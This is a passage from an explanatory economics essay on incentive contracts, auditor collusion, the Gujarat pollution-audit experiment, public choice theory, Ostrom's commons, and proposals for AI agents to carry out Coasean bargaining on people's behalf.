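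Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal pointed out in 1984 that the outsider has a reason to bribe a partner not to work. If one partner stops working, the practice earns $9,000 and the outsider takes all of it, so the outsider would be willing to pay a partner somewhat more than $500 to stop. The contract also has a second equilibrium in which nobody works, because no partner can reach the target alone.

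Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that Holmstrom's contract does not generally produce efficient effort when the partners dislike risk. But such partners may not need an outsider. They can use what Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract, which punishes all of them except one when the team falls short. If a lottery decides who escapes and takes the income, a partner who did no work would have a one-in-ten chance of $9,000. That is worth $900 on average, more than the $500 from working, so the threat works only if the partners dislike the gamble enough to prefer the $500.

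### When only part of the job is measurable

The neighbours could pay their inspector for each visit, since visits are easy to count. But an inspector who hurries between factories has less time to inspect each one closely. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how to pay an agent who divides their attention between tasks like these.

Suppose an extra visit is worth $100 to the neighbours but uses up an hour of careful checking worth $60. The neighbours should then pay $40 per visit, even if they can count visits perfectly. If the lost checking is worth $100 or more, they should pay a fixed wage and nothing per visit. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate of pay also allows for errors in measurement:

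*α* = (*B*₁ − *sB*₂) / (1 + *rσ*²*k*)

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little extra effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and *s* is how much unmeasured effort each unit of measured effort displaces. In the denominator, *r* is how much the agent dislikes risk, *σ*² is the size of the measurement errors, and *k* is how quickly measured effort becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of it. If doing one task makes the other easier, *s* is negative and the best rate of pay is higher.

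The formula applies only if the agent will put some effort into the unmeasured task without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is realistic, because people often enjoy their work up to a point. An agent on a fixed wage is also willing to divide that effort however the principal asks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests don't measure. Some teachers may even cheat. They mention one in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her students the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating.

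Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Homeowners can easily see when the work is done, but they would struggle to write down what counts as careful work or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without these qualities, a fixed payment is best even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily, and their contracts often do reward punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that homeowners may also avoid these bonuses because they often change their plans, which would void the deadline.

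Evidence from business fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Studies found that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure. In fast food, a franchisee who owned a restaurant typically kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while the manager of a similar company-owned restaurant usually received no explicit bonus. A manager with a large bonus for this month's sales might neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which belongs to the company.

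Splitting the work can help. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that a principal with two agents should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, with stronger incentives for the first. The neighbours could pay one inspector by the visit to read the meters and pay another a salary to investigate suspicious readings. A principal can also limit an agent's other activities, for example by banning private work during office hours.

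Better measurement can therefore lead to worse work if the principal rewards every number that becomes available. An extra measure never hurts a principal who knows when to ignore it.

### When the inspector and the factory make a deal

An inspector who finds a factory's filter switched off can take a bribe to keep quiet. If a report would lead to a $50,000 fine, the factory would pay up to $50,000 for silence. In 1986, Tirole modelled this problem with a principal, a supervisor and the agent the supervisor watches. The principal can prevent a bribe by offering the supervisor at least as much for an honest report as the agent could offer for a false one.

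The reward can be smaller than the fine if bribery is wasteful. If the factory has to spend $20,000 of its $50,000 on hiding the payment, a reward of $30,000 is enough. But an inspector who earns $30,000 for each violation has a reason to report false ones. The neighbours could reduce the fine to make bribes smaller, but then the factory would lose less from an honest report.

They could instead hire a second inspector to repeat one visit in five and dismiss the first if the results disagree. To deter a $50,000 bribe, the first inspector's job must then be worth $250,000 more to them than their next best alternative. The second inspector might also accept a bribe.

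Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, model two agents who can make side deals with each other. The agents work one after the other and know things about the project that the principal does not. Neither can pay out more than they have, so some side deals are impossible, and the principal can influence which ones happen by choosing how to divide the rewards between them. When agents have limited means, it therefore matters who starts with the rights or the money, unlike in the situation Coase described.

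### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996, a court-ordered scheme in the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring heavily polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose its own certified private auditor and paid them directly. Under the rules, no auditor could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and one who filed false reports could lose their certificate. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

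Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly selected about half of them for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
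- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges check some plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just below the limit, because it shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

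The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore came from the auditors' incentives, and not just from better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued, as auditors in the new system placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings.

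The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the four economists' own research centre, reports a 28% reduction. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings, the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they have other evidence that those readings were genuine.

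Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's behaviour probably explains this pattern, because honest audits gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

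Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests this change helped by itself. The researchers doubt that a higher fee alone would have worked, because auditors could have kept the extra money and carried on as before. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

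The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. In every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. The question of who chooses and pays the auditor also arises with AI developers.

Gujarat adopted the main changes statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, plants pay a fixed price for their audits, and software assigns auditors at random so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice.

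India's national rules are looser. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the Environment Audit Rules of 2025 let either the authorities or the plants hire auditors. The rules forbid auditors from having other financial ties to the plants they audit, but leave the method of payment to later guidelines. The pollution boards that would have to act on the audits are also short of staff, with 5,671 of the state boards' 11,562 posts vacant.

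A new agency will certify the auditors, monitor their work and discipline them. Debadityo Sinha of the legal research group Vidhi told Mongabay India that the agency could yield to pressure from industry or government if it is not independent. In March 2026, the environment ministry gave the role to the National Productivity Council. The council comes under the government department that promotes industry, and its president is the minister for commerce and industry, according to Hindustan Times' *National Productivity Council to strengthen environmental compliance mechanisms*.

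## Why do political institutions fail to correct these problems?

Many of the remedies described so far rely on a government to make every household pay for clean air, tax automated tasks or stop factories from choosing their own auditors. But voters, politicians and officials also have private information and interests of their own, so when a market fails, it does not follow that a government would do better.

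In *Politics Without Romance* (2003), the economist James Buchanan complained that mid-20th-century theories of market failure compared real markets with an idealised politics. Economists had worked out many ways in which markets fall short of an ideal outcome, and usually assumed that a government could correct them. According to Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), Demsetz had called this mistake the "nirvana approach" in 1969 and wanted economists to compare real institutions with one another. Such comparisons are hard to do well, and Cole (2013) argues in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* that Demsetz's own 1967 article on property rights made the same mistake.

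Buchanan, one of the founders of public choice, lists the field's three starting assumptions in *Public Choice*: only individuals make choices, they choose rationally, and politics is a form of exchange between them. Jane Shaw explains in an encyclopedia entry that public choice economists accept that people in politics have some concern for others, but assume that self-interest is their main motive.

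### How many people should have to agree?

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and the economist Gordon Tullock imagined a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which issues will come up. If only a few people have to agree before the group acts, they will often make decisions that harm this person. Requiring more people to agree reduces this harm, and requiring unanimity eliminates it. But reaching agreement then takes more time and effort, which rise sharply near unanimity because each person can hold out for a larger share of the gains. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* concludes that the best rule minimizes the total of the expected harm and the time and effort needed to agree.

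Suppose, using invented numbers, that unwelcome decisions would cost a household $1,000 a year if anyone could act for the whole town. This harm falls steadily to zero as the share *s* of households that must agree rises to 100%. Persuading people costs each household $840 times *s*, and holdouts cost it $40 times *s*/(1 − *s*).

| Share that must agree | Harm from unwelcome decisions | Cost of persuasion | Cost of holdout | Total | Total if persuasion is free |
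|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $700 | $252 | $17 | $969 | $717 |
| 50% | $500 | $420 | $40 | $960 | $540 |
| 80% | $200 | $672 | $160 | $1,032 | $360 |
| 90% | $100 | $756 | $360 | $1,216 | $460 |
| 99% | $10 | $832 | $3,960 | $4,802 | $3,970 |

The best rule requires half the households to agree when persuading them takes a lot of effort, and 80% when it takes none. Easier persuasion therefore moves the best rule toward unanimity, but holdouts keep it from getting there. If the losses from holdouts also fell by three-quarters, the best rule would require 90%. Better communication might not reduce those losses, because people who hold out already understand the proposal and are trying to get more money.

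Buchanan and Tullock applied similar reasoning to the size of a country in *The Costs of Decision-Making*. A majority takes 51 people in a country of 100 voters and 501 in a country of 1,000. Agreement is easier to reach in the smaller country, so the smaller country should normally require a larger share of its voters to consent. The chapter also describes towns where a change to the permitted use of a property could go ahead unless 20% of nearby owners objected. Getting consent from 80% of owners is much easier than getting it from all of them, because a stubborn owner who asks for too much may not find enough others to join the protest.

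Majority rule has no special status in this theory. Buchanan and Tullock saw little reason to prefer 51% to 49%, and thought people would want something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away their property. They assumed that everyone agrees on the voting rules at the start and that nobody can predict which side they will be on later. They accepted that their argument has little relevance to a society with lasting divisions, where a dominant group would have no selfish reason to give others an equal say.

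They also thought rational people would eventually reach every worthwhile bargain, though it might take a lot of wasted time. Later theorems about private information show that some of these bargains may never happen, which strengthens the case against requiring unanimity.

### What voting rules cannot do

A group choosing among several options also needs a way to combine its members' preferences. Suppose three councillors must choose among taxing smoke, requiring filters and doing nothing.

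| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | tax | filters | nothing |
| **Ben** | filters | nothing | tax |
| **Cara** | nothing | tax | filters |

Ann and Cara prefer the tax to filters, Ann and Ben prefer filters to doing nothing, and Ben and Cara prefer doing nothing to the tax. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If the council holds two votes in a row, whoever decides their order can make any of the three options win. For example, if the council first chooses between the tax and filters, the tax wins and then loses to doing nothing.

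The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule cannot solve this problem in general. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. He also required that the group prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of any two options depend only on how people rank those two. The only rules that meet all these requirements make one person a dictator, whose preferences the group follows whatever anyone else wants.

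Despite Arrow's theorem, majority rule works consistently if there are only two options, or if the options lie on a scale and each person prefers those closer to their favourite. Suppose five councillors' preferred limits on a factory's smoke are 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90 tons a year. A limit of 30 tons will beat any other, because at least three councillors prefer it to anything higher and at least three prefer it to anything lower. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when people score the options instead of just ranking them, but they may then exaggerate their scores.

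Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed separately in the 1970s that dishonest voting is a problem for rankings too. Suppose nine councillors each vote for one option and the option with the most votes wins. Four rank the tax first, filters second and doing nothing last. Three rank doing nothing first, filters second and the tax last. The other two rank filters first, doing nothing second and the tax last. If everyone votes honestly, the tax wins with four votes. But the two who want filters can get a result they prefer to the tax by voting for doing nothing, which then wins with five votes.

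The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers any voting rule that picks one winner without using chance, when at least three options can win and voters may rank the options in any order. Under such a rule, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, unless one voter always determines the winner.

Honesty is still the best strategy in a majority vote between two options, or when the council adopts the middle of the five reported limits. In the second case, the councillor who wants 90 tons would not change the result by claiming to want 500. The theorem does not apply to the Clarke–Groves rule, which uses payments and assumes that people value outcomes in money, but that rule needs an outside subsidy in the earlier filter example.

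The theorem also does not show that dishonest voting is easy. The two councillors who wanted filters needed a good idea of how the others would vote. More capable voters could predict this better, so they might vote dishonestly more often.

### Rational ignorance and concentrated interests

Most voters know little about most policies, and the economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that their ignorance is rational. Suppose a policy costs a voter $25 a year and their vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election. On average, voting against the policy saves them far less than a cent a year, which is too little to justify even a minute spent studying it.

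In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler used this reasoning to explain why industries often get favours that most voters would oppose. His main example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 per person. If 100 companies shared half of this, each would gain $25 million a year and have a strong reason to learn about the policy and lobby for it. Small groups like this are also easier to organise, as Olson argued. A politician who opposes the quota therefore gains determined opponents but few votes.

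Stigler proposed that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. This is the theory of regulatory capture, although Stigler did not use the phrase. He argued that industries usually prefer rules that keep out competitors over cash subsidies, because a subsidy would attract new companies to share it. When he wrote, American regulators had not allowed a new major airline since 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 17,000 in 1955, while the freight they carried grew enormously.

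Stigler expected politics to reflect voters' weaker preferences better if voters could get information and express their views more easily. But a voter with free information would still have almost no chance of deciding an election, and so would have little reason to act on that information.

#### Testing the theory of capture

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking business from railways, mainly on short routes, so railways wanted low limits. Some states' limits were fairly obviously meant to protect railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

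Stigler predicted that states would set higher truck weight limits where farms had more trucks, railways carried freight over longer distances and roads were better. For four-wheel trucks, data from 48 states supported all three predictions, and together the three factors accounted for 50% of the variation in the limits. Each extra 100 miles in the average rail journey was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, the same factors accounted for only 24% of the variation, and the effect of better roads could have been due to chance.

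His test on occupational licences was weaker. He expected states to license an occupation sooner if it had more members and they were concentrated in cities, where they could organise more easily. He studied 11 occupations, and more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. He acknowledged that the results were not robust.

Even the trucking result has another explanation. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that rail journeys are longer in sparsely populated states, where heavy trucks also endanger fewer people. A government that cared only about the public might therefore have set the same limits. They add that Stigler's theory did not anticipate the deregulation of American airlines and trucking a few years later, or the environmental rules that industry opposed.

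Later economists weakened the claim. In Sam Peltzman's 1976 model, a regulator wants political support from both consumers and industry, so it gives neither group everything it wants. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's view that even useful rules can protect large companies from competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective more easily than small ones can. The American banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their high costs drove many smaller banks out of business.

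### Agencies that want larger budgets

Officials, like lobbies, have something to gain from government. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), William Niskanen argued that they want larger budgets, which bring them staff, influence and promotion. An agency is often the only supplier of its service and the only one that knows what the service costs. Niskanen assumed that it can therefore offer the legislature a single package to accept or refuse as a whole.

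In the earlier example of a town buying water at $6 per unit, the town does best to buy four units. They cost $24 and are worth $32 to the town, so it gains $8. But suppose a public agency supplies the water and offers the town eight units or none. Each extra unit is worth less than the last, so eight units are worth only $48, which is also what they cost. The town has no reason to refuse, and if it accepts, the agency's budget doubles from $24 to $48 and the town loses the $8 gain.

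Niskanen's agency supplies too much, unlike a company with private information about its costs, which supplies too little. This result depends heavily on the agency making the legislature a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A legislature that can ask for the price of four units, compare agencies or audit their costs will do better. Niskanen later accepted that officials may care more about the part of the budget they can spend freely than about its total size, so they might supply less and spend the savings on pleasant offices and extra staff.

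### The cost of competing for favours

Until the 1960s, economists measured the harm from a monopoly mainly by the worthwhile sales it prevented. Tullock added the time and money that people spend trying to get one. Economists call a gain from political favour a rent, and they call spending of this kind rent seeking. (An information rent comes from private information instead.)

Tullock's 1980 model works like a raffle. Several companies compete for a licence worth *V*, and each company's chance of winning is its share of all the lobbying. If a company buys *x* hours of lobbying at *c* dollars an hour and its rivals buy *y* hours in total, its expected profit is:

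*Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *cx*

The company should keep buying hours until the next one costs as much as it adds to the expected prize, which happens when:

*Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = *c*

With *n* identical companies, *y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, so each company buys *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*c*) hours. Multiplying this by *c* and *n* gives the total amount they spend:

*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*

The price of an hour, *c*, cancels out. If the licence is worth $100 million and lobbying falls to a tenth of its price for everyone, the companies buy ten times as much, spend the same amount and have the same chances of winning.

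| Number of companies | Price of an hour | Hours per company | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $500 | 50,000 | $50 million |
| 2 | $50 | 500,000 | $50 million |
| 10 | $500 | 18,000 | $90 million |
| 10 | $50 | 180,000 | $90 million |

Total spending does change if the technology helps only some competitors or brings in new ones. Corchón's *The theory of contests* shows that contestants with lower costs are more likely to win. If one of two companies pays $50 an hour and the other still pays $500, the first wins 91% of the time. Each spends only about $8 million, because the weaker company has little chance of winning and the stronger one doesn't need to spend more. The companies spend less on lobbying, but the licence usually goes to the one with lower lobbying costs, which may not be the better supplier.

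Spending also depends on how much an extra hour of lobbying affects the decision. Corchón describes a version in which each company's chance of winning depends on its hours raised to the power *ε*. For values of *ε* up to 1, total spending is *ε* times the amount above, so a regulator half as responsive to differences in lobbying would halve the waste.

Companies seem to spend much less on lobbying than the model predicts, a puzzle that Dickson and other economists call the Tullock Paradox. *Where are the Rent Seekers?* (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016) supports two explanations that Tullock proposed. One is that lobbying groups suffer from free riding, just like the neighbours who want a filter. Suppose two industries with 1,000 companies each compete over a rule worth $100,000 to every company in the winning industry. The prize is worth $100 million in total, but if each company decides separately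 how much to contribute, the two industries together spend only $50,000. Companies could therefore spend much more on lobbying if something helped them organise it.

Tullock's other explanation for low spending on lobbying is that politicians in democracies have to hide their favours from voters. In one of his examples, a city wants to help its bus drivers, but voters would object to a large pay rise. The city instead runs nearly empty buses to create more jobs. The drivers have less to gain from lobbying, but the city wastes money on the buses. Low spending on lobbying is therefore weak evidence that political favours do little harm. Hillman and Ursprung note that direct data are scarce because governments have no incentive to collect them. They expect rent seeking to be worse in autocracies, where rulers can hand out favours openly.

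### The case for democratic efficiency

The economist Gary Becker argued in the 1980s that competition between lobbies limits the damage. Suppose farmers can get $100 million from either a simple subsidy that costs taxpayers $110 million or a complicated quota that costs them $200 million. Taxpayers have more reason to fight the quota, so the subsidy is more likely to survive. Efficient policies have a similar advantage. If the factory and its neighbours are equally good at lobbying, the neighbours should get the filter installed, because the smoke costs them more than the filter would cost the factory.

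Becker left the cost of lobbying out of this conclusion, although he acknowledged elsewhere that it is a waste. According to Hillman and Ursprung, Toke Aidt showed in 2003 that Becker's argument also requires every group, including the losers, to organise and take part. Taxpayers have an incentive to stay passive, and this incentive is strongest when the policy is very wasteful, so the worse policy can win.

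The economist Donald Wittman went further in *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995). He argued that theories of political failure assume that voters are remarkably foolish, that politicians face little competition, or that political bargaining is extremely difficult. In his view, none of these is generally true. When politicians waste money, their rivals can offer voters something better. Parties have reputations to protect, which makes their promises more credible, and legislatures have committees and leaders that make deals easier to strike.

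Wittman also argued that voters can make good decisions without studying every policy. They can follow the advice of a party or group they trust and discount what lobbyists tell them. Their mistakes may also cancel out. Suppose 90% of voters know nothing and choose between two candidates at random, while the other 10% know which candidate is better. The better candidate gets half of the uninformed votes and all the informed ones, and wins with 55%.

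This works only if the mistakes are random. If 60% of the uninformed voters prefer the worse candidate, the better one gets 46% of the vote and loses. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters make systematic mistakes about economics, for example by underestimating the benefits of foreign trade. A voter who is wrong about trade bears almost none of the cost, and so has little reason to reconsider. Wittman's argument is more convincing for results that voters can easily see, such as a recession, than for policies like the oil quota, whose costs are hidden in prices.

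### Communities that make their own rules

Besides governments and markets, communities can sometimes manage shared resources through their own rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had avoided ruining resources such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals this way, in some cases for centuries. Many economists had expected users to ruin these resources unless a government took control or divided them into private property.

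In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allows villagers to graze only as many cows on the shared mountain pasture as they can feed through the winter. A local official checks the numbers and has a reason to do so, because the official keeps half of any fines. In Alanya, a Turkish fishing town, fishers used to fight over the best spots. They began drawing lots for their starting places each September and moving along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. A fisher who finds someone else at a good spot on their turn will complain immediately, so the system needs no inspector.

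These communities had a good deal in common, although their rules differed. Ostrom summarised it in eight design principles:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what people contribute is in proportion to what they get.
- Most of the people who have to follow the rules can help change them.
- Those who monitor the resource are users themselves or answer to the users.
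- Penalties are small for a first offence and larger for serious or repeated ones.
- Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
- Higher levels of government let the users make their own rules.
- In large systems, small groups run local matters and belong to larger groups that deal with wider ones.

Ostrom also studied communities that failed, and they followed fewer of the principles. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found that most of the evidence supported her list. But the studies were not experiments, and communities whose members already trust each other may find it easier both to adopt good rules and to look after the resource.

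Ostrom's cases show that people can monitor and punish one another without an outside authority running the system, though communities still need governments to at least tolerate their rules. The conditions in these cases also made cheating easier to detect and punish, since the users usually lived near one another, expected to stay and could see much of what their neighbours were doing.

The resources in Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* each lay within one country and supported between 50 and 15,000 people. People can build larger groups from smaller ones, as Spanish irrigators did, but this gets harder when the resource is global. Ostrom and four colleagues discussed the difficulties in *Science* in 1999. Faster change leaves people less time to learn from experience. People who ruin a local fishery can sometimes move elsewhere, but they have nowhere to go if they damage the whole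 planet. Global agreements need each country's voluntary consent, so a government can hold out for special treatment before it joins.

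## Which obstacles to bargaining would more capable AI agents remove?

Ostrom's villagers worked out their rules over years of living side by side, but the people affected by a passing truck will never meet its driver. Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity, argues that AI agents could bargain for such people.

In his proposal, everyone has a personal AI agent that learns what they want. If your child has asthma, your agent asks a high price for letting diesel trucks into your street. A delivery company's agent compares the price with the cost of a detour and picks the cheaper option. If a neighbour goes into labour, the agents on the route drop their prices to let her through.

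Suppose a truck's fumes cost each of 40 households 5 cents, or $2 in total, while a detour would cost the driver $1. The detour is worthwhile, but no one would spend an evening negotiating to save $1. AI agents could negotiate the deal for a fraction of a cent. Transaction costs prevent a huge number of small deals like this, and Krier's case is strongest for these deals.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, make a similar case for markets. AI agents can collect quotes from many sellers at once and keep negotiating for months, because this takes computing power rather than a person's time. They could start bargaining over a summer rental a year and a half ahead. They would also be harder to exploit than people, who often choose phone contracts that don't suit how much they call.

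Shahidi and colleagues expect the largest benefits from market designs that have so far been too demanding for people to use. In one such design, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, each worker applies to their favourite employer. Employers provisionally keep the applicants they like best and reject the rest, who apply to their next choice. This repeats until every worker has either been kept by an employer or run out of choices. No worker and employer then prefer each other to the matches they got, and workers do best by ranking employers honestly. Nobody can rank thousands of employers by hand, but an AI agent could do it from a conversation about what the worker wants.

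### Krier's bargaining club

A developer who needs every nearby homeowner's consent to put up a building might face an owner who holds out for an absurd price. To address this, Krier suggests that the owners form a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these minimums into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. Krier argues that owners gain nothing by overstating their minimums, because doing so might prevent a deal, and if the deal goes ahead they all get a common clearing price.

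Suppose five owners have minimums of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000. If they all have to agree and all get the same payment, each must get at least $50,000, or $250,000 in total. The owner with the highest minimum therefore sets the price. If that owner claims a minimum of $75,000 and the developer is willing to pay $400,000 in total, the deal still goes ahead and each owner gets $25,000 more.

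The risk of losing the deal doesn't deter this owner, because an honest report gains them nothing even if the deal succeeds. Suppose the developer's limit is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $500,000. Claiming $75,000 cuts the chance of a deal from 50% to 25%, but raises the owner's average gain from nothing to $6,250. The five minimums total only $150,000, so the building would be worthwhile 70% of the time.

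Krier's argument does work when the owners compete. If the developer needed only four of the five plots, the club could sell the four with the lowest minimums and pay each owner the fifth owner's minimum. None of the four could raise their payment by overstating their minimum. But when the developer needs everyone's consent, there is no excluded owner whose minimum can set the price.

The club could use the Clarke–Groves rule, which pays each owner the developer's limit minus the other owners' minimums. Each owner then does best by reporting their true minimum, but with a limit of $400,000 the payments add up to $1.4 million, so someone outside the club has to provide $1 million. Alternatively, the developer could name a price and each owner could say yes or no. Owners gain nothing by overstating their minimums here either, but a single refusal stops the project. If each minimum is equally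 likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000 and the developer offers $75,000 each, five owners all accept 24% of the time and 20 owners only 0.3% of the time. Faster negotiation would not change these figures.

#### A tax on declared values

Krier proposes reducing the voting weight of people who keep naming absurd prices, or charging them a regular fee set as a percentage of the price they claim. He compares the fee to a Harberger tax, under which owners declare what their property is worth and pay tax on that amount.

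Suppose the developer needs the consent of just one owner, whose true minimum is $50,000. The developer's limit is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000. The table shows the owner's best claim at different fees, where each fee is the total the owner pays while the project is under discussion.

| Fee | Owner's best claim | Chance of a deal | Owner's average gain after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
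| None | $75,000 | 25% | $6,250 |
| 5% | $72,500 | 27.5% | $2,563 |
| 10% | $70,000 | 30% | −$1,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | 50% | −$25,000 |

The fee reduces padding, but the owner becomes honest only when it reaches 50%. At that rate, someone who wants the street to stay as it is loses $25,000. An owner who could stay out of the scheme and keep their veto would do so if the fee were above about 8.6%, and a fee that low only brings the claim down to about $70,700. The fee would therefore have to be compulsory to remove most of the padding, and a town council could impose it but a voluntary club could not. The club could share the revenue equally among its members, but the owners who cared most about the street would still pay in more than they got back.

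Krier also wants any group that blocks a project to compensate the wider public for losses such as higher rents. Owners would no longer have the right to refuse without paying, but everyone else would have a reason to exaggerate what the project is worth to them.

#### What Krier leaves to the state

Krier's proposal is meant for harms that people could reasonably accept in return for payment. He does not expect bargaining to prevent catastrophes. He accepts that his system could do little to stop someone who intends to release a pathogen, because that person isn't looking for a deal. If a discovery let one person threaten civilisation, Krier would want the state to prohibit its use instead of letting people put a price on the risk. He thinks AI agents might still help the state coordinate its response.

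### What better prediction would change

AI might also be able to estimate what people refuse to reveal. The effect on bargaining depends on where the estimates fall. In the piano example, even the best voluntary mechanism without a subsidy lost about 16% of the possible gains. The table compares that example with cases where both parties know each other's values to within $100.

| Seller's possible values | Buyer's possible values | Average gain available | Unavoidable loss | Share lost |
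|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0–1,000 | $0–1,000 | $167 | $26 | 16% |
| $450–550 | $450–550 | $16.67 | $2.60 | 16% |
| $450–550 | $500–600 | $52 | $4.77 | 9% |
| $400–500 | $550–650 | $150 | $0 | 0% |

If both ranges shrink to the same narrow interval, the loss and the gain both become ten times smaller in dollars, and the parties still miss 44% of the worthwhile sales. If the ranges no longer overlap, the loss disappears, because any price in the gap suits both parties.

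Better prediction makes the second case much more common. Suppose AI can tell which $100 band each person's value falls in ($0–100, $100–200 and so on) and both parties know the result. For nine pairs in ten, the two values fall in different bands, so the parties know for certain whether to trade. Only the remaining pairs lose any gains from trade, and their possible gains are small. The average loss across all pairs drops from $26 to 26 cents, about 0.16% of the possible gains.

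The effect could be even larger for groups. In the earlier example of a large town, clean air costs $400 per household and households value it at anywhere from $0 to $1,000, but the town can't collect the money because everyone can claim not to care. If AI could place each household in the right $100 band, the town could charge each one the lowest value in its band. Nobody would lose by agreeing, and the town would collect an average of $450 per household, more than the $400 cost. Prediction this accurate would remove the obstacle that Mailath and Postlewaite identified.

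It would also give people a reason to mislead the predictor. A household that knows that its purchases and messages will determine its bill may stop buying air purifiers or complaining about smoke. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) gives an example of how large the losses can be. A shopkeeper sees the same customer on two days. Each day the customer would pay up to some fixed amount for a single item, and in dollar terms that amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100.

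A shopkeeper who remembers the customer charges $30 on the first day. If the customer buys, the shopkeeper raises the price to $60 on the second day, and otherwise keeps it at $30. Customers foresee this, so those who value the item at between $30 and $60 turn down the $30 price on the first day. The shopkeeper makes $45 on average. A shopkeeper who could credibly promise to forget the customer would charge $50 each day and make $50 on average.

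The shopkeeper would therefore be better off knowing less. But when the shopkeeper forgets, customers' average gain falls from $32.50 to $25. Privacy can help or hurt the customer, depending on how it changes the price.

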